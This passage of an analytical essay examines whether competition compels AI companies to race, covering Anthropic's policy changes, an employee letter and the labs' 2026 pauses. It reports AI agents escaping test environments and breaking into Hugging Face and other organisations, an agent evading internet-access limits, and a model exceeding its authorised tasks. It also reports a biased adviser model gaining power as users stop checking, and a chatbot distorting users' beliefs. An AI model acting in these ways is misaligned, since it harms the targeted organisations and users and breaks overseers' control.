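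*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that can only give advice. The system gains power as its user stops questioning it, so testing single answers for danger can miss the problem. If a manager checks 90% of the advice at first, and this share falls by a tenth each month, she checks about 25% after a year and about 7% after two. This weakens Davidson's defence if the adviser is slightly biased, because she would have mostly stopped checking by the time the bias mattered. A truthful adviser would do much less harm, and might tell her to check more often.

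The best evidence from actual use is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), whose authors include Douglas and Duvenaud. The paper examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' fears of persecution or wrote personal messages that they apparently sent word for word.

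These rates are low, though a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 of the first kind. The researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Users tended to rate the more disempowering conversations more highly, which supports Davidson's suggestion that the market may not reward truthful advisers.

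*Who's in Charge?* connects its findings with Kulveit's argument by suggesting that people will compete at work with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If such teams work faster than people alone, they could take over important work even if they express distorted values. The conversations show that some distortion occurs, but they don't show that teams with distorted values outcompete people working alone.

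Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people, which means keeping staff who know how to make them. A hospital might turn off its scheduling system for one day a year and see whether its managers could still assign beds and surgeons. The exercise would cost money and delay some patients, so a hospital with close competitors would have a reason to skip it unless a regulator required all of them to run it.

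## AI companies and governments invoke their rivals, 2018 to 2026

When OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, no regulator could require AI companies to hold back. The Charter warned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. This would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI has never announced that a rival met that condition. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

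### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This promise did not depend on what its rivals did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

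Anthropic argues that the world would be less safe if it fell behind, whereas Marx's factory owner feared for his own business. Anthropic's argument holds only if the company is more careful than those that would replace it, and every company can believe this about itself.

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will still do, depending on its competitors. The last row of the table below shows the case the appendix leaves out.

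| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
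| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No delay |

The second row describes a player in an assurance game, but the condition is hard to meet. If Anthropic had five competitors and thought each 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all five were careful would be 59%. The pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race, where one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay.

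Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that if the promise had always depended on competitors, the original policy could have said so. Frontier Voices quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

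### What the employees' letter asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that later that month 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

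OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count made soon after publication, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter is good evidence that some of the people in charge would prefer everyone to be able to slow down. It is weaker evidence of what the companies' other managers and investors want.

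Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the labs' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". If the signatories meant what they said, an assurance game describes it better, since they seem willing to slow down once they know that others will. Reliable inspection might then be enough to get them to slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time "without sacrificing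 commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

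### The president and the brakes

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in late September, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He has also argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). In China, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

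Rivalry may not have compelled Trump. Romero quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins", which sounds more like ambition than fear. A president who wants to win may not prefer mutual restraint.

His administration had also shown that it could restrain American companies when it wanted to, at least for a few weeks. That summer Anthropic suspended two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it.

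### What the pauses cost

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. The pause is weak evidence against compulsion. It did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long, since the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to its rivals' conduct, since its own agents had just attacked another company.

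OpenAI then made larger sacrifices. In September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI gave up a product while a rival advanced, which competition should prevent according to the argument. But customers might not have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions, so a monopolist might have shelved it too.

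Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. In November it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted this delay, which makes it a better test of the argument that competition compels than the August pause. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, Anthropic was giving up about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese companies.

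Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company had first sold shares to the public that month, at $83 each. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost Anthropic once rivals have released more models. The company had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), so it had new products to sell during the delay.

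The suspension of Fable 5 may be the most informative case, because Anthropic did not choose its timing. A company that pauses voluntarily will probably do so when pausing would hurt it least. A few weeks without its best models did not ruin Anthropic. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described the company as winning the AI race.

None of this shows that a company could keep holding back for years. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on future ones, though it exempts safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company needed 120 days to develop each generation of models, and all that work stopped during the wait, each generation would take 134 days with Anthropic's current wait and 180 to 210 days with the one Amodei proposes.

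| Wait after each model | Time per generation | Generations in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 5.4 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 3.5 |

A company that waited 14 days while its rivals did not wait would fall less than one generation behind in two years. A 90-day wait would put it more than two and a half generations behind. The table overstates the setback, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, but it shows why a company might accept a short wait alone and want a law before accepting a long one. Anthropic's choice of 14 days is probably better evidence of competitive pressure than its statements are, unless 14 days is as long as it wants to wait.

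### Attempts to change the rules

Amodei had already written in January 2026, in an essay Lockwood quotes, that "the only solution is legislation". OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. The companies wanted legislation, as the Staffordshire potters had in 1863.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five elements for such a law:

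- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Every leading company would admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait before using a new model to improve its successors.
- If a model's capabilities passed set limits before its safeguards had caught up, the government could stop its training or use.

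He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied.

Congress has passed nothing like this. Republicans have mostly followed Trump, but Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and may push a bill through, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

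American states have acted first. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and Illinois SB 315, a more recent measure, covers the most advanced models. The sponsors of three state laws said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that agents' attacks on real companies should serve as "a warning shot to us all". A state can bind every company that does business there, so a developer gains little by moving its headquarters. But requiring developers to publish plans doesn't slow them down, and no American state can bind a laboratory that works only in China.

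On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but warned that if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments, it could endanger the public. Because the accord is voluntary, it barely weakens the fourth premise of the competitive-compulsion argument, that nobody can enforce an agreement.

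The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It does not limit what either can build, though the talks might eventually lead to limits.

### Who benefits from having no choice

The claim that "our rivals leave us no choice" is also convenient for a company that wants to proceed. Anthropic's revised policy immediately freed it from a promise that might have cost it money, while the industry-wide rules it recommended had not been adopted. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. A company that holds this view has a reason to keep building even if its American competitors would agree to stop.

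Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gives is the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first, but he also says that AI will bring great benefits and that he thinks companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined. If he wouldn't, he has reasons to continue besides rivalry, and the argument that competition compels him applies only to how fast he develops AI.

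Other critics think the companies want regulation because it would benefit them. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the leading company should set its competitors' pace. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that firms with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and shut out newcomers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

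Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain size, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He also says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that careful companies can start a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The exemptions answer the charge of shutting out small firms, since they protect those firms whatever Anthropic's motives are. Amodei's reply is less convincing about large competitors, because a rule that slows all the leaders equally would help whichever of them was ahead.

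The embedded evaluators offer outsiders a way to check such claims. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz reports that neither it nor OpenAI has given them full employee access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Those secrets are valuable because the companies have rivals, so competition also hinders the inspections that might help restrain it.
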